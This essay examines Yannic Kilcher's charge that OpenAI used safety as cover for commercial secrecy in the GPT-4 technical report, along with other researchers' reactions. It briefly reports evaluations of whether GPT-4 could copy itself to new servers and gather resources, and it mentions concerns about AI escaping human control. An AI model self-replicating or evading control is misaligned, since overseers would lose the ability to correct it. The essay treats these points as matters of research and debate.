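# Yannic Kilcher's criticism of the secrecy of OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report

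## What the GPT-4 report left out, and who Yannic Kilcher is

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text how to continue whatever text a user gives it. OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released it on 14 March 2023 with a 98-page technical report. AI companies had long used technical reports, which are usually not peer reviewed, to explain how they built their models. OpenAI used this one mostly to show how well GPT-4 performed and what risks its testers had found, and disclosed almost nothing about how it built the model. Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a large following on YouTube, criticised the secrecy and in particular the use of safety to justify it. He was helping to build an open rival to ChatGPT at the time.

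In a single sentence, OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4" as its reasons for including no further details about the architecture (including the model's size), the hardware, the training compute, the construction of the dataset or the training method. It did not say which reason applied to which item, or how much each one weighed. The competition was clear from Fortune's (2023) coverage on the day of the release, which noted that OpenAI had struck a $10 billion partnership with Microsoft in January, that Microsoft was already building the technology into its Bing search engine, and that Google was stepping up its own work in response.

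### The withheld details

The architecture is the design of a neural network: how many layers of calculation it has, how they connect, and how many parameters they hold. Parameters are the values that training adjusts, and a model's size usually means how many it has. The trained values are called weights, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. An outsider who has only the architecture would still need to do the training, but could work out how much memory and money the model takes to run, and ask whether a new ability came from a better design or just from more parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper on GPT-4's predecessor GPT-3, included a table of eight models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, with the number of layers in each (96 in the largest), so that readers could follow how performance changed with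 size.

Hardware means the type and number of chips used for training. An outsider can use these to estimate the cost and electricity, and to judge who else could afford to attempt the same thing. OpenAI disclosed little about hardware even in 2020, when it wrote only that it had used Nvidia's V100 chips on part of a cluster provided by Microsoft. In the GPT-4 release post, it wrote only that it had designed a supercomputer with Azure, Microsoft's cloud business.

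Training compute is the total amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Researchers care about it because performance tends to improve smoothly as compute grows, which makes it the fairest yardstick for comparing one developer's methods with another's. A common rule of thumb puts it at six operations for every parameter and every token, a token being a word or a piece of one. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so anyone can do the sum:

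6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations.

For GPT-4 OpenAI published neither factor and no total.

Dataset construction covers where the text came from, how much came from each source, and how the developer filtered it. Outsiders can use these details to look for private or copyrighted material, poorly represented languages and viewpoints, and contamination, which is the presence of test questions in the training data. Contamination inflates a model's score, much as a leaked exam inflates a student's. Brown and colleagues reported the sources of GPT-3's training examples: 60% came from a filtered crawl of the web, 22% from pages that people had linked to, 8% from each of two collections of books, and 3% from Wikipedia. (The shares add up to more than 100% because of rounding.) They also disclosed that they had tried to remove test questions from the data, but a bug in the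 filter left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. They instead measured the effect of the overlap and either dropped the suspect results or marked them with an asterisk.

OpenAI checked GPT-4 for contamination too. It reported that the model had seen a minority of the exam problems during training, and said it believed the scores were representative. That may well be right, but nobody outside the company could repeat the check without knowing what was in the training data.

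The training method consists of the settings that govern how fast the model learns and the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. The best known of these stages is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People first write examples of good answers, and the model learns to imitate them. People then rank several of the model's answers to the same question, and a second model learns to predict those rankings. Finally, the developer trains the main model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI confirmed that it used this technique on GPT-4, with an extra reward for refusing harmful requests. It did not disclose how much human feedback it collected or what settings it used. Without those details, another laboratory cannot reproduce the result or find out which step produced which behaviour.

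### What OpenAI did disclose

In the report, OpenAI confirmed that GPT-4 is a Transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models since Google researchers introduced it in 2017. OpenAI trained the model to predict the next token, using publicly available and licensed data, and then tuned it on human feedback. Much of the field was doing the same in 2023, so competitors learned very little from these details.

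Most of the main text is about results. GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers, while the previous model, GPT-3.5, scored around the bottom 10%. OpenAI also translated a large multiple-choice test into 26 languages, and in 24 of them GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 and other language models did in English.

The scientifically most interesting part deals with prediction. OpenAI wanted to know how good GPT-4 would be before paying for the full training run, so it trained much smaller models by the same method and extended the trend. The quantity it predicted was the loss, a measure of how badly a model guesses the next token, and it fitted a curve of the form

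L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is the training compute, b is negative, and c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. Models with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute were enough to predict its final loss accurately. OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, this time from models with no more than a thousandth of the compute. But it drew its charts on a scale where GPT-4's compute equals 1, and left out the values of a, b and c. A reader learns that the method worked and gets no help in applying it.

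The report's last 60 pages are the system card, which describes GPT-4's risks, the tests for them and the safeguards OpenAI added. More than 50 outside experts in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk had tried to get GPT-4 to behave harmfully. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether the model could earn money and copy itself to new servers, and found that it could not. OpenAI also measured its safeguards, and reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. OpenAI therefore did disclose risks, though it chose which ones to write up.

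OpenAI also promised to give further technical details to selected third parties, but didn't name them or say when it would do so. They would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

### How OpenAI had published before

OpenAI had already withheld material on safety grounds once, with GPT-2. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the post that introduced the model, gave its size (1.5 billion parameters) and described its training data, eight million web pages that OpenAI had found by following links rated well by users of the forum Reddit. OpenAI held back the dataset, the training code and the weights because it worried that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce spam and abuse. The post also quoted the company's 2018 charter, which predicted that "safety and security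 concerns will reduce our traditional publishing".

OpenAI then released the model in stages. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) recount that it published a version with 124 million parameters in February 2019, one with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August. Between releases, OpenAI watched online forums for signs of misuse and lent the larger models to four research institutions for study. It found people discussing misuse but hardly anyone attempting it. Nine months after the first announcement, OpenAI released the full model with its code and weights.

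The GPT-3 paper came out the following year, with the figures given above. OpenAI never published GPT-3's weights, and Brown and colleagues did not say which books were in the two book collections. Customers used the model through an API, which let their own software send text to OpenAI's servers and get an answer back. Closed weights were therefore nothing new at OpenAI by 2023. But the company had at least described GPT-2 in 2019 when it withheld the model, whereas it sold subscribers access to GPT-4, its flagship model, without describing it. It also added competition as a reason for withholding information and listed it first in the 2023 report, while the 2019 post had mentioned only misuse.

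The GPT-2 episode can also be used to partly defend the later secrecy. Students at the Technical University of Munich and at Brown University replicated GPT-2 without OpenAI's help, and Solaiman and colleagues concluded that "security through obscurity" could no longer work for a model that the company had already described and partly released. Someone who thinks GPT-4 is dangerous could therefore argue for withholding its description as well as the model itself, since replicators start from the description.

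### Yannic Kilcher

Kilcher holds a doctorate in AI from ETH Zurich and is chief technology officer of DeepJudge, a Swiss startup whose software searches legal documents. Most people in the field know him from YouTube, where he explains new research papers and comments on AI news. His channel had more than 230,000 subscribers in November 2023, when he appeared on the Super Data Science Podcast (*SDS 733*).

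He was also controversial on questions of safety because of GPT-4chan, a project unrelated to GPT-4. In June 2022, he trained an openly available model on posts from a notoriously hateful section of the message board 4chan, let bots write over 30,000 posts there without telling the users, and put the model online for anyone to download (The Gradient, 2022). In *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*, Mellor (2022) reports that Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, accused him of experimenting on people without consent or oversight. Hundreds of researchers signed a statement condemning the deployment. Kilcher called it a prank and asked his critics for one concrete instance of harm. That reply gave them a reason to discount what he later said about safety.

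OpenAssistant, the rival to ChatGPT, began a few months later. According to The Decoder, Andreas Köpf, Huu Nguyen, Christoph Schuhmann and Kilcher founded it in December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT appeared. Kilcher has described himself as "mostly the noisemaker" who lent the project his audience while others did more of the work. In the November 2023 interview he explained that people outside the big companies lacked good base models and, above all, the human feedback that turns a base model into an assistant. The OpenAssistant team knew roughly what to collect from an earlier OpenAI paper on a model called InstructGPT, but with ChatGPT, he said, OpenAI "didn't even say how they did it exactly". By his own account, then, he had been working around OpenAI's withholding for months before he objected to it in March 2023.

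The project relied on volunteers, who did one small job at a time on a website: write an opening question, reply as the assistant would, reply as the user would, label a message for quality, or rank several answers. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) report in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that more than 13,500 people produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. The message count makes the dataset look a little fuller than it was, since 52,159 of its 66,497 conversations consisted only of an unanswered opening question, and 10,968 were complete. Companies usually kept this kind of data to themselves, but the team published it in April 2023, a month after GPT-4 came out, under a licence that let anyone use it.

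The team also released models, and people confuse two terms for such models throughout the debate. Strictly, an open-source model comes with the code and the information about its data that others need to study and rebuild it. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, even if the developer releases nothing else. Kilcher and many others call both "open source". OpenAssistant published its own code and data, but it built its largest model on Meta's LLaMA, whose licence prohibited commercial use.

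Kilcher announced the end of the project in a video on 24 October 2023. According to Willison's (2023) summary of the announcement, *OpenAssistant is Completed*, the team considered the project a success because other developers had trained models on its data, but could no longer justify the work of running the servers and moderating contributions.

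## Kilcher's argument that safety served as cover for commercial secrecy

Kilcher responded to the release in March 2023 with a video, *GPT-4 Is Here! What We Know So Far*. Its entry in his podcast feed, *Yannic Kilcher Videos (Audio Only)*, consists of three hashtags and links to OpenAI's product page, its research post and the technical report. The entry has no summary or transcript, so it shows his subject and sources but not what he said.

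Other entries in the feed show that he was following OpenAI's commercial turn. Shortly before the release, an episode of ML News, his regular news round-up, had a segment called "OpenAI becomes more business-friendly", with a link to an article on the company's plan to sell customers dedicated computing capacity. Another episode has a segment called "GPT-4 announced!", but its only link is to a German article in which Microsoft gave a week's notice of the model, so he may not have discussed the technical report there. In May 2023 he spent just over two minutes on "Ilya Sutskever on safety vs competition". Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, had by then explained the secrecy in public several times. The title shows that Kilcher knew Sutskever had compared the two reasons, but not what Kilcher thought of the comparison.

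Kilcher's views are much better documented in a podcast interview that its host, Krohn, posted as *OpenAssistant* (2023) on 21 November 2023. In it, Kilcher complained about how little OpenAI had disclosed about ChatGPT and said the company had "gone full business". Krohn raised a common argument for keeping models proprietary, that their owners can control who uses them if they become dangerous. In the Super Data Science transcript, Kilcher calls this a strange idea and answers that "if it's proprietary, the proprietary will be able to control the rest". He then accused the big providers of drafting and lobbying for every major regulation of their own products. He said companies like OpenAI want as many rules as possible "so we make sure that no one catches up with us".

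He named no particular regulation, and "every" is surely too strong, but he had a recent example available. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a US Senate subcommittee for licensing and testing requirements before companies release AI models, according to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*. Kilcher made a video about that hearing. A licence that costs OpenAI little could be too expensive for a volunteer project like OpenAssistant.

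These remarks are about ChatGPT and regulation, and he did not mention the GPT-4 report in them. The two charges are close but different. A company that lobbies for rules is trying to limit what others may do, while a company that withholds a parameter count limits only what it publishes itself. Applied to the technical report, his reasoning would run roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI is a business that makes money by staying ahead of its rivals.
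2. Rivals would catch up faster if they knew how it built GPT-4, so OpenAI profits from secrecy.
3. Secrecy looks selfish when a company defends it on commercial grounds, and responsible when it defends it on safety grounds.
4. OpenAI therefore has a reason to talk about safety whether or not safety affected the decision, and outsiders should discount what it says.

This is plausible, but it only justifies suspicion, because a company can profit from a policy and also have a good reason for it. To establish that safety was a cover, a critic has to show that competition was OpenAI's main motive, not just one of them, and that OpenAI did not mean what it said about safety.

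### Sutskever's explanations

OpenAI named competition as a motive for its secrecy in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Sutskever went much further in interviews. The day after the release, Kahn (2023) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'* that Sutskever had told Fortune the secrecy was primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment", and that OpenAI did not want commercial rivals to replicate its achievement quickly. Sutskever cited safety as a reason to limit information about future models, whose abilities he said could be "easily very harmful".

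In *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, Vincent of The Verge also quoted Sutskever as saying that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for withholding details of GPT-4, but that this would change as models became more potent. Fortune repeated the admission two days later and asked whether the name OpenAI still made sense. When Vincent asked whether fear of copyright claims was one reason for withholding the training data, Sutskever replied that training data "is technology", and that OpenAI withheld it for pretty much the same reason as the number of parameters.

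At Stanford on 26 April, an interviewer asked him whether OpenAI had closed its models for safety or because it needed money from Microsoft and others. He said that current capabilities were "still not that high", so safety was not yet driving the decision, and that the field was "in the competitive phase" (Stanford eCorner, *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI*, 2023).

Sutskever's answers are about as strong as evidence of a motive gets, because executives seldom play down the nobler of their two reasons, and he played down safety three times in six weeks. His answers also suggest that competition would have led OpenAI to withhold GPT-4's details even if the model had been harmless, and that its dangers would probably not have been enough without competition, so safety seems to have made little difference to the decision in 2023.

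Sutskever was only one of several leaders at OpenAI, and others may have weighed the reasons differently. He was also talking at Stanford about open-sourcing, which usually means releasing a model's weights, rather than about publishing facts on how a company built it. But that makes his admission more damaging, if anything. Releasing weights is more dangerous than publishing a description, because users who have the weights can remove the model's safeguards. If the danger did not yet justify withholding GPT-4's weights, it could hardly justify withholding the number of parameters.

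The charge of insincerity is much weaker. If OpenAI had wanted to use safety as cover, it would hardly have let its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, tell reporters the next day that safety mattered less. OpenAI had also withheld GPT-2 over fears of misuse in 2019, when it had far less to sell. Sutskever's position was consistent, too. At Stanford he said that nobody should open-source a model that could set up a biological research laboratory by itself, doing the paperwork, renting the space, hiring the technicians and running the experiments. He expected such models to come, and thought safety would then be the obvious reason for keeping them closed.

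In the same Stanford talk, he called for clear government rules on training more powerful networks, according to Stanford eCorner's *Ethical AI Regulation* (2023). Anyone who shares Kilcher's suspicions will see this as more lobbying against rivals. But someone worried about safety would ask for the same rules, so his request can't settle the question.

Kilcher is not well placed to settle the question. In the November interview, Krohn asked him about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Kilcher said he was a big fan of the everyday kind, in which an assistant understands a request without elaborate instructions. On whether AI might one day destroy humanity, he said "I don't know how to engage with that, honestly", because the discussion turned philosophical after half a sentence. This was candid, but someone who finds an argument too strange to engage with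 may easily conclude that the people who make it have some other purpose. He was quick to see bad faith elsewhere too, and in his feed he described an August 2023 news story about a supermarket's recipe bot and chlorine gas as "a prime example of intellectual dishonesty of journalists and AI critics". Besides, Sutskever's laboratory example involves very little philosophy, since the danger in it comes from people giving orders to a capable tool.

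Kilcher's charge holds only against the wording of the report. OpenAI did not say there how much each of its two reasons for secrecy mattered, so a researcher who read only the report would have given safety more weight than Sutskever did. This emphasis was misleading, and OpenAI could have avoided it by including in the report what he told Fortune.

### Who could have used the missing details

Kilcher did not always object to commercial motives. He told Krohn that Meta released its models for free partly to drive down the prices that OpenAI and Google can charge, and to encourage developers to build applications for Meta's platforms. He still thought the releases were "really cool". He was judging Meta by what its policy did for other people. Applying the same standard to OpenAI means asking whether the details it withheld would have been most useful to a rival, someone planning misuse,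 or an outside auditor.

The report withheld GPT-4's number of parameters, among other details. A rival could have used that number to estimate how many chips a comparable service would need and how low OpenAI could set its prices. Rivals already knew the general direction to take, because Jakub Pachocki, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told Kahn that GPT-4's greater size and larger training data seemed to be part of the reason for its better accuracy. A fraudster who uses GPT-4 to write phishing emails would have gained nothing from the number, since he uses the model through OpenAI's servers however large it is. An auditor would have learned a little, mainly whether the improvement over GPT-3.5 came from scale or from better methods, but almost nothing about whether the model is safe to use.

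Publishing the training compute would also have helped rivals, who could have compared their own results with OpenAI's at the same level of spending. A criminal could have used the figure only if he could afford a training run on that scale, and someone with that much money is in effect another rival. The figure would have been more useful to regulators, because the rules that Sutskever wanted for training more powerful networks need some measure of how powerful a network is likely to be, and training compute is an obvious candidate. But OpenAI could have reported it to a government in confidence.

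The contents of the dataset are the hardest case because they would have been valuable to both rivals and auditors. Kilcher in effect agreed with Sutskever that they were commercially valuable. He told Krohn that he did not expect a different architecture to make a giant difference as long as developers could scale it up, whereas OpenAssistant had set out to remedy a lack of data, in its case human feedback.

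The dataset matters to an auditor largely because of contamination, meaning overlap between the training data and the tests. In footnotes to the report, OpenAI disclosed that parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, had accidentally got into the training set, and that it had deliberately included some of the practice questions from GSM-8K, a mathematics test. It left out the BIG-bench results and flagged the GSM-8K score. Readers know about both cases because OpenAI looked for the overlap and chose to report it, but with access to the data they could have checked for themselves.

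A complete list of the websites OpenAI collected might also have helped misusers, who could plant text on those sites to try to influence the next model, or try to extract private information from those sites out of the current one. That is a reason not to publish a complete list, but a summary like the one in the GPT-3 paper, with a percentage for each broad source, would have given an attacker very little.

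So direct misuse is a poor reason for withholding any of these details, which would have helped a rival far more than a criminal. The only good safety reason for keeping them from the public would be that helping rivals is itself dangerous.

### Secrecy as a way to slow a race

There is a respectable argument for that, and OpenAI made part of it in the system card. It warned of "acceleration risk", the danger that developers race each other, lower their safety standards and build more powerful systems sooner. OpenAI gave this as one of its reasons for spending eight months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the launch. Expert forecasters it consulted predicted that delaying GPT-4's release by another six months and publicizing it more quietly would each reduce the acceleration.

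The case for secrecy is that if OpenAI published its recipe, rivals would match GPT-4 sooner. OpenAI would lose its lead and come under pressure to release its next model early to win it back, leaving everyone less time for testing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of AI, describes how companies come under pressure to match a rival that reduces its safety testing to release faster, and how they often cut short planned safety evaluations to respond to a competitor's breakthrough.

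If this is right, keeping a secret from a competitor can be a safety measure, and OpenAI's reasons can't be cleanly divided into commercial and cautious ones. A company could truthfully cite both for the same decision. Kilcher's reply to Krohn, that proprietary owners end up controlling everyone else, does not answer this, because it is about too few companies having power and the racing argument is about too many companies hurrying to get it. Both worries can be justified at once. Sutskever said as much at Stanford, where he gave the concentration of power as the main argument for open source.

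Still, the argument only partly fits what OpenAI did. Rivals hurry when they see a new ability, and OpenAI announced GPT-4's abilities publicly and started selling access the same day. Google could tell it was behind without knowing the parameter count. The forecasters' two suggestions were about the timing and publicity of the launch, and withholding technical details carries out neither. Secrecy may even make a race worse if competitors who can't tell how far behind they are assume the worst. A longer lead improves safety only if the leader spends the extra time on safety, which outsiders can't check without some of the information the leader is withholding.

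Sutskever did not use the racing argument when he explained the secrecy to Fortune and The Verge. He described copying by rivals as a commercial problem, and his safety concern was that people would do harm with more capable models. The racing argument is therefore better as a justification for the secrecy than as an explanation of why OpenAI chose it.

### Kilcher's own stake

Kilcher himself stood to gain from openness. OpenAssistant's volunteers could have saved a good deal of work if OpenAI had disclosed how much human feedback it used and how it used it. His audience also liked open models. In the interview, he complained about people who profit from criticising AI ("I point out flaws in LLMs, I get clicks, I get money"), but a YouTuber can profit from criticising OpenAI in the same way.

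Kilcher may still have had something to protect when he spoke to Krohn. The interview came out four weeks after he announced the end of OpenAssistant, but he said in it that the team was "still collecting" data, so he and Krohn may well have recorded it before the announcement. His company DeepJudge also had secrets. Its software searches both by keyword and by meaning, and he called the exact way it combines the two "our more proprietary tech". He evidently did not object to trade secrets as such. But he did not claim that this one protected the public, so keeping it does not make him a hypocrite for criticizing the use of safety to justify secrecy.

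Kilcher's interests are a good reason to look for evidence that does not depend on him. There is plenty about OpenAI's main motive, because Sutskever supplied it and had little to gain by doing so. Kilcher judged OpenAI's sincerity mostly by inferring from who profits, and a listener who applied that test consistently would have to discount Kilcher as well.

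## How other researchers reacted in March 2023

Researchers began criticizing the report the day it came out. Kilcher criticized OpenAI's motives, but many of the other researchers' objections would apply whatever the company's motives were.

### Research or product announcement

William Falcon created PyTorch Lightning, an open-source machine learning library, and runs the company Lightning AI. The day after the release, he told VentureBeat that OpenAI was trying to "masquerade as research". He said people are skeptical when a company advertises its product as ten times faster than something else. A researcher who reports a test result also publishes the code and describes the data, so that others can repeat the test. The GPT-4 report looked like a research paper but gave readers no way to check its results.

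The look of the document annoyed other people too. Ben Schmidt, a vice president at the data-mapping company Nomic AI, pointed out that OpenAI had used the page template of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for a document it published on its own website with a company listed as the author. Marcus, a long-standing critic of the big AI companies, wrote that he didn't expect Coca-Cola to present its secret formula, but that he also wouldn't give it scientific credit for advances nobody could examine. David Picard, a researcher at the École des Ponts ParisTech, asked OpenAI to change its name and complained that the technical report had "no technical information whatsoever". He was exaggerating, since OpenAI did describe how it predicted GPT-4's performance from much smaller models.

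Nathan Lambert, who was working on open reproductions of models like GPT-4 at the company Hugging Face, wrote a more careful review. In *GPT4*, published in Interconnects, he called the report "a dud from a scientific perspective" and the release "science-washing". He had to look for clues in places such as the list of credits, which named 24 people who had watched over the training run. He found that hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim that the run was mostly stable. But he also thought that a confirmed GPT-4 would be much easier to reproduce than a rumoured one, and he praised the system card as a roadmap for anyone testing their own product for dangerous behaviour.

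Falcon's view of OpenAI's motive was close to Kilcher's. He thought OpenAI was hiding its methods because others had copied each of its earlier products, and faster each time. Unlike Kilcher, he said a company has every right to prevent this, and he believed OpenAI had real concerns about harm and had been thoughtful about them. Taken strictly, his complaint about masquerading does not call for more disclosure, because OpenAI could have resolved it by publishing marketing material instead.

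Falcon worried about the precedent OpenAI was setting. He expected startups without academic roots to conclude from its example that they didn't have to tell anyone what they were doing. He contrasted OpenAI with Google, which in his view had always written papers that others could in principle replicate.

### What the missing data meant for the test scores

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, soon found a concrete problem with the secrecy. *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, a post on their blog AI Snake Oil, is about contamination, which occurs when a model is tested on problems that were in its training data. The post starts from a discovery by the programmer Horace He, who gave GPT-4 problems from Codeforces, a website that runs programming competitions. GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Its training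 data ended in September 2021, so it could have seen the old problems with their solutions, but not the new ones.

Ten problems of each kind is a small sample, but the split is very unlikely to be luck. If GPT-4 had been equally good at both kinds, the chance that its ten successes would all be old problems is 1 in 184,756. It is also unlikely that the recent problems were simply harder, because Narayanan and Kapoor tested GPT-4 on problems from different times in 2021 and found that it regularly solved easy ones from before 5 September but none from after 12 September. They didn't report how many they tried, but there is no obvious reason for the problems to become much harder in the same week that the training data ended. Given only a problem's title, GPT-4 also produced a link to the contest in which it had appeared, with the round number off by one. GPT-4 had no internet access, so it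 must have memorised this.

The post does not show that OpenAI's published scores were wrong. OpenAI had used recent problems for its own Codeforces test, and GPT-4 did very badly on it. For most of the other exams, Narayanan and Kapoor knew of no clean way to separate old questions from new ones, so they could not repeat the experiment. They also inferred that OpenAI had used a fresh exam for its most famous result, the bar exam, because it had brought in outside legal specialists to help. (Other researchers later questioned that result on different grounds as well, including how OpenAI had worked out the percentile.)

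The two could examine OpenAI's method of looking for contamination, which they called "superficial and sloppy". OpenAI removed all spaces and symbols from the exam questions and the training data, picked three random strings of 50 characters from each question, and searched for them in the training data. If it found any of the three, it counted the question as contaminated. It then recalculated the score without the contaminated questions. This method catches verbatim copies but can easily miss a question that somebody had reposted with different names and numbers, even though a model that has seen the reposted version has a large advantage.

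Access to the data would have let outsiders run a better search, but it would not have settled the dispute. They would still have had to decide how similar two questions must be before one gives away the answer to the other, and Narayanan and Kapoor admitted that there is no objective way to decide this.

The problem also affected other people's research, because scientists usually compare a new method with the best existing model. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, argued that closed models should not be the standard of comparison. A model that has seen the test questions looks unbeatable, which discourages work on alternatives, and academics have to pay a company, often out of public grants, to study its product. According to Willison, in *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*, Anna Rogers had already proposed in April 2023 that nobody should have to compare their work with a model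 that is not "open and reasonably reproducible".

A company can also withdraw a closed model. In the week after GPT-4's release, OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would shut off code-davinci-002, an older model on which researchers had based many papers about how to write instructions for language models.

All this supports Kilcher's objection to the secrecy but not his accusation about OpenAI's motives, because contamination does the same damage whatever the reason for hiding the data.

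### Safety claims that outsiders could not check

In Vice's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy*, Sasha Luccioni, a research scientist at Hugging Face and Rogers's co-author, said she had read the report and the system card and had "more questions than answers". As a scientist, she found it hard to rely on results that she could not verify or replicate. She also objected that OpenAI had disclosed neither the hours of human labour behind the model nor the emissions from training it, so the missing hardware details mattered to others besides OpenAI's rivals.

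Falcon similarly argued that when GPT-4 went wrong, researchers outside OpenAI would not be able to suggest a fix without knowing how the company had built it. He compared the model to a bank that doesn't belong to the industry's regulator.

In *Calling it shut on OpenAI*, a Twitter thread posted on the day of the release, Schmidt (2023) argued that users need to know a model's biases to decide where not to use it, and that OpenAI's choices "make this impossible". He had some reason to distrust OpenAI's choice of training data, because he had found it "crazy easy" to turn up awful material when his company mapped a public recreation of the Reddit-based collection used to train GPT-2. But "impossible" is too strong, since anyone with access to GPT-4 could ask it thousands of questions and measure how its answers differ between, say, men and women. With the training data, they could also have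 learned where else to look and why the differences arise.

Even the people OpenAI invited to test the model worked without this information. Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur who spent hundreds of hours testing early versions, said on the podcast ChinaTalk that OpenAI told its outside testers nothing about how it was making the model. He still found serious problems. An early version, trained to be helpful but not yet to refuse, answered when he asked how to kill as many people as possible. Testers can evidently find dangerous behaviour without knowing the number of parameters, but they cannot tell from a few hundred hours of questions what they have missed.

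Kilcher touched on this argument in the SuperDataScience interview that November. Krohn described the case for openness as having as many people as possible examine a system's risks, and Kilcher replied that this camp had historically been right in almost every case. He gave no example and turned immediately to who profits from regulation. The critics of March 2023 made the accountability case much better than he did, and they did not have to show that anyone at OpenAI was insincere.

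### Copyright, profit and sincere belief

Schmidt ended his thread by saying he found it hard to believe that OpenAI was hiding its training data only because of competition and safety, the reasons it had given. He suggested that secrecy also made it harder for people to sue over the use of their work. Artists had recently sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Its developers had trained it on LAION-5B, a public dataset that anyone could search for their own pictures, but nobody outside OpenAI could search GPT-4's training data this way.

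Gizmodo also suspected that OpenAI was protecting itself from unexpected legal trouble, and noted that the company was already fighting a proposed class action over Copilot, a programming assistant it had developed with GitHub. Gizmodo asked OpenAI about its reasons but got no answer.

The suspicion that OpenAI kept quiet for fear of lawsuits is reasonable, but there is little direct evidence for it. OpenAI was already in court over training data, so it had an obvious interest in not publishing a list of what it used, and its lawyers would probably have advised against publishing one whatever its scientists thought. But the threat of lawsuits can explain only why OpenAI withheld the dataset, since no author could sue over the number of parameters or the type of chip. The suspicion adds to the reasons for doubting that safety drove the decision, which helps Kilcher's argument, but it also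 complicates that argument because fear of competitors may not have been the only commercial motive.

The critics whose views were closest to Kilcher's were sure that OpenAI's motive was competition. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, tweeted that OpenAI's people were "just protecting their place in the market", since anyone else with the resources could do what they had done. Catherine Flick, who studies computing and social responsibility at De Montfort University, told Fast Company Middle East that the safety reason was a "cop-out" and that the decision was "entirely the competitive landscape". Both went further than Sutskever, who admitted only that competition mattered more than safety.

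Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, was at least as hostile. She tweeted that OpenAI was "willfully ignoring the most basic risk mitigation strategies" while claiming to work for the benefit of humanity. Bender considered documenting the training data a basic safety measure, so in her view, withholding that documentation for safety's sake undermined safety. She read the decision cynically but allowed that some of the report's authors might sincerely believe they were acting for safety.

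Bender's second possibility, that OpenAI's staff meant what they said about safety, is a real alternative to Kilcher's explanation. If safety was a pretext, critics might embarrass the staff into changing course by showing who profits. If the staff were sincere, exposing the profits would achieve nothing, and critics would have to argue about which dangers are real and whether secrecy reduces them.

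### Those who wanted OpenAI to publish less

Some people thought OpenAI was right to withhold the details, and several of them thought it was still publishing too much. On LessWrong, a forum where many members fear that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, one commenter called the decision good, saying it reduced risk and might set a norm for other developers. He expected most of the details to come out within about three months anyway, through leaks or clever guesses.

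Another commenter there disagreed that guesses would be worth much. He argued that an outsider could infer a good deal from the report and its authors' earlier papers, but that a company deciding whether to spend a billion dollars on a rival model needs certainty. Exact formulas and a record of what had failed might bring a new competitor into the race months or years earlier. This is the most concrete form of the racing argument, and it is a convincing reason to withhold that kind of detail. It is a much weaker reason to hide the rough proportions of web pages and books in the training data.

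The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went further in *AI #4*. He considered OpenAI's original plan to share its research openly a terrible mistake, and gave the company great credit for increasingly admitting it. He chided OpenAI for releasing Evals, its software for testing language models, which he saw as a sign that it hadn't quite learned its lesson. Labenz, by contrast, recommended Evals to anyone worried about safety. Mowshowitz did want OpenAI to keep older and weaker models, such as code-davinci-002, available to academics.

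Mowshowitz did criticize OpenAI on other grounds. The company had concluded that GPT-4 was "probably" not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, and he thought "probably" was not certain enough to justify releasing a model. On ChinaTalk he complained about the "complete appropriation of the idea of safety". He said the word had once referred to the problem of AI systems escaping human control, but companies now used it for chatbots saying something offensive or embarrassing. He and Kilcher both distrusted the way AI companies talked about safety, but Kilcher thought the talk served to keep competitors down, while Mowshowitz thought it distracted from the danger that worried him most.

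Kilcher's general answer to people like Mowshowitz, given in the November interview, was that "doomers" get attention for having extreme opinions. That may be true of some bloggers, but it hardly applies to an anonymous forum member who approves of the report leaving out the parameter count. People with no stake in OpenAI's profits wanted the secrecy for safety reasons, so the argument for it wasn't just invented for commercial purposes, even if OpenAI found it convenient.

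### How far the critics spoke for the field

Journalists gathered these reactions by picking out striking tweets and calling people who had already complained, not by surveying researchers. They also relied on the same few people. Vice, for example, quoted Schmidt's thread and Falcon's interview with VentureBeat. Many of the critics had a professional interest in openness. Luccioni and Lambert worked for Hugging Face, and Falcon's company was built on open-source software. Falcon said that many of the people tweeting were OpenAI's competitors, whose main complaint was that they couldn't replicate the results.

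A LessWrong member remarked that the common opinion on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, was that the secrecy was horrible, while on LessWrong some users welcomed it and others mocked it.

Many researchers seem to have tolerated the secrecy. Rogers and Luccioni complained that numerous studies since the launch had used GPT-4 as a baseline or as an object of study. Some of those researchers may well have disliked the secrecy but felt they had to use GPT-4, since reviewers expected a comparison with the best model available.

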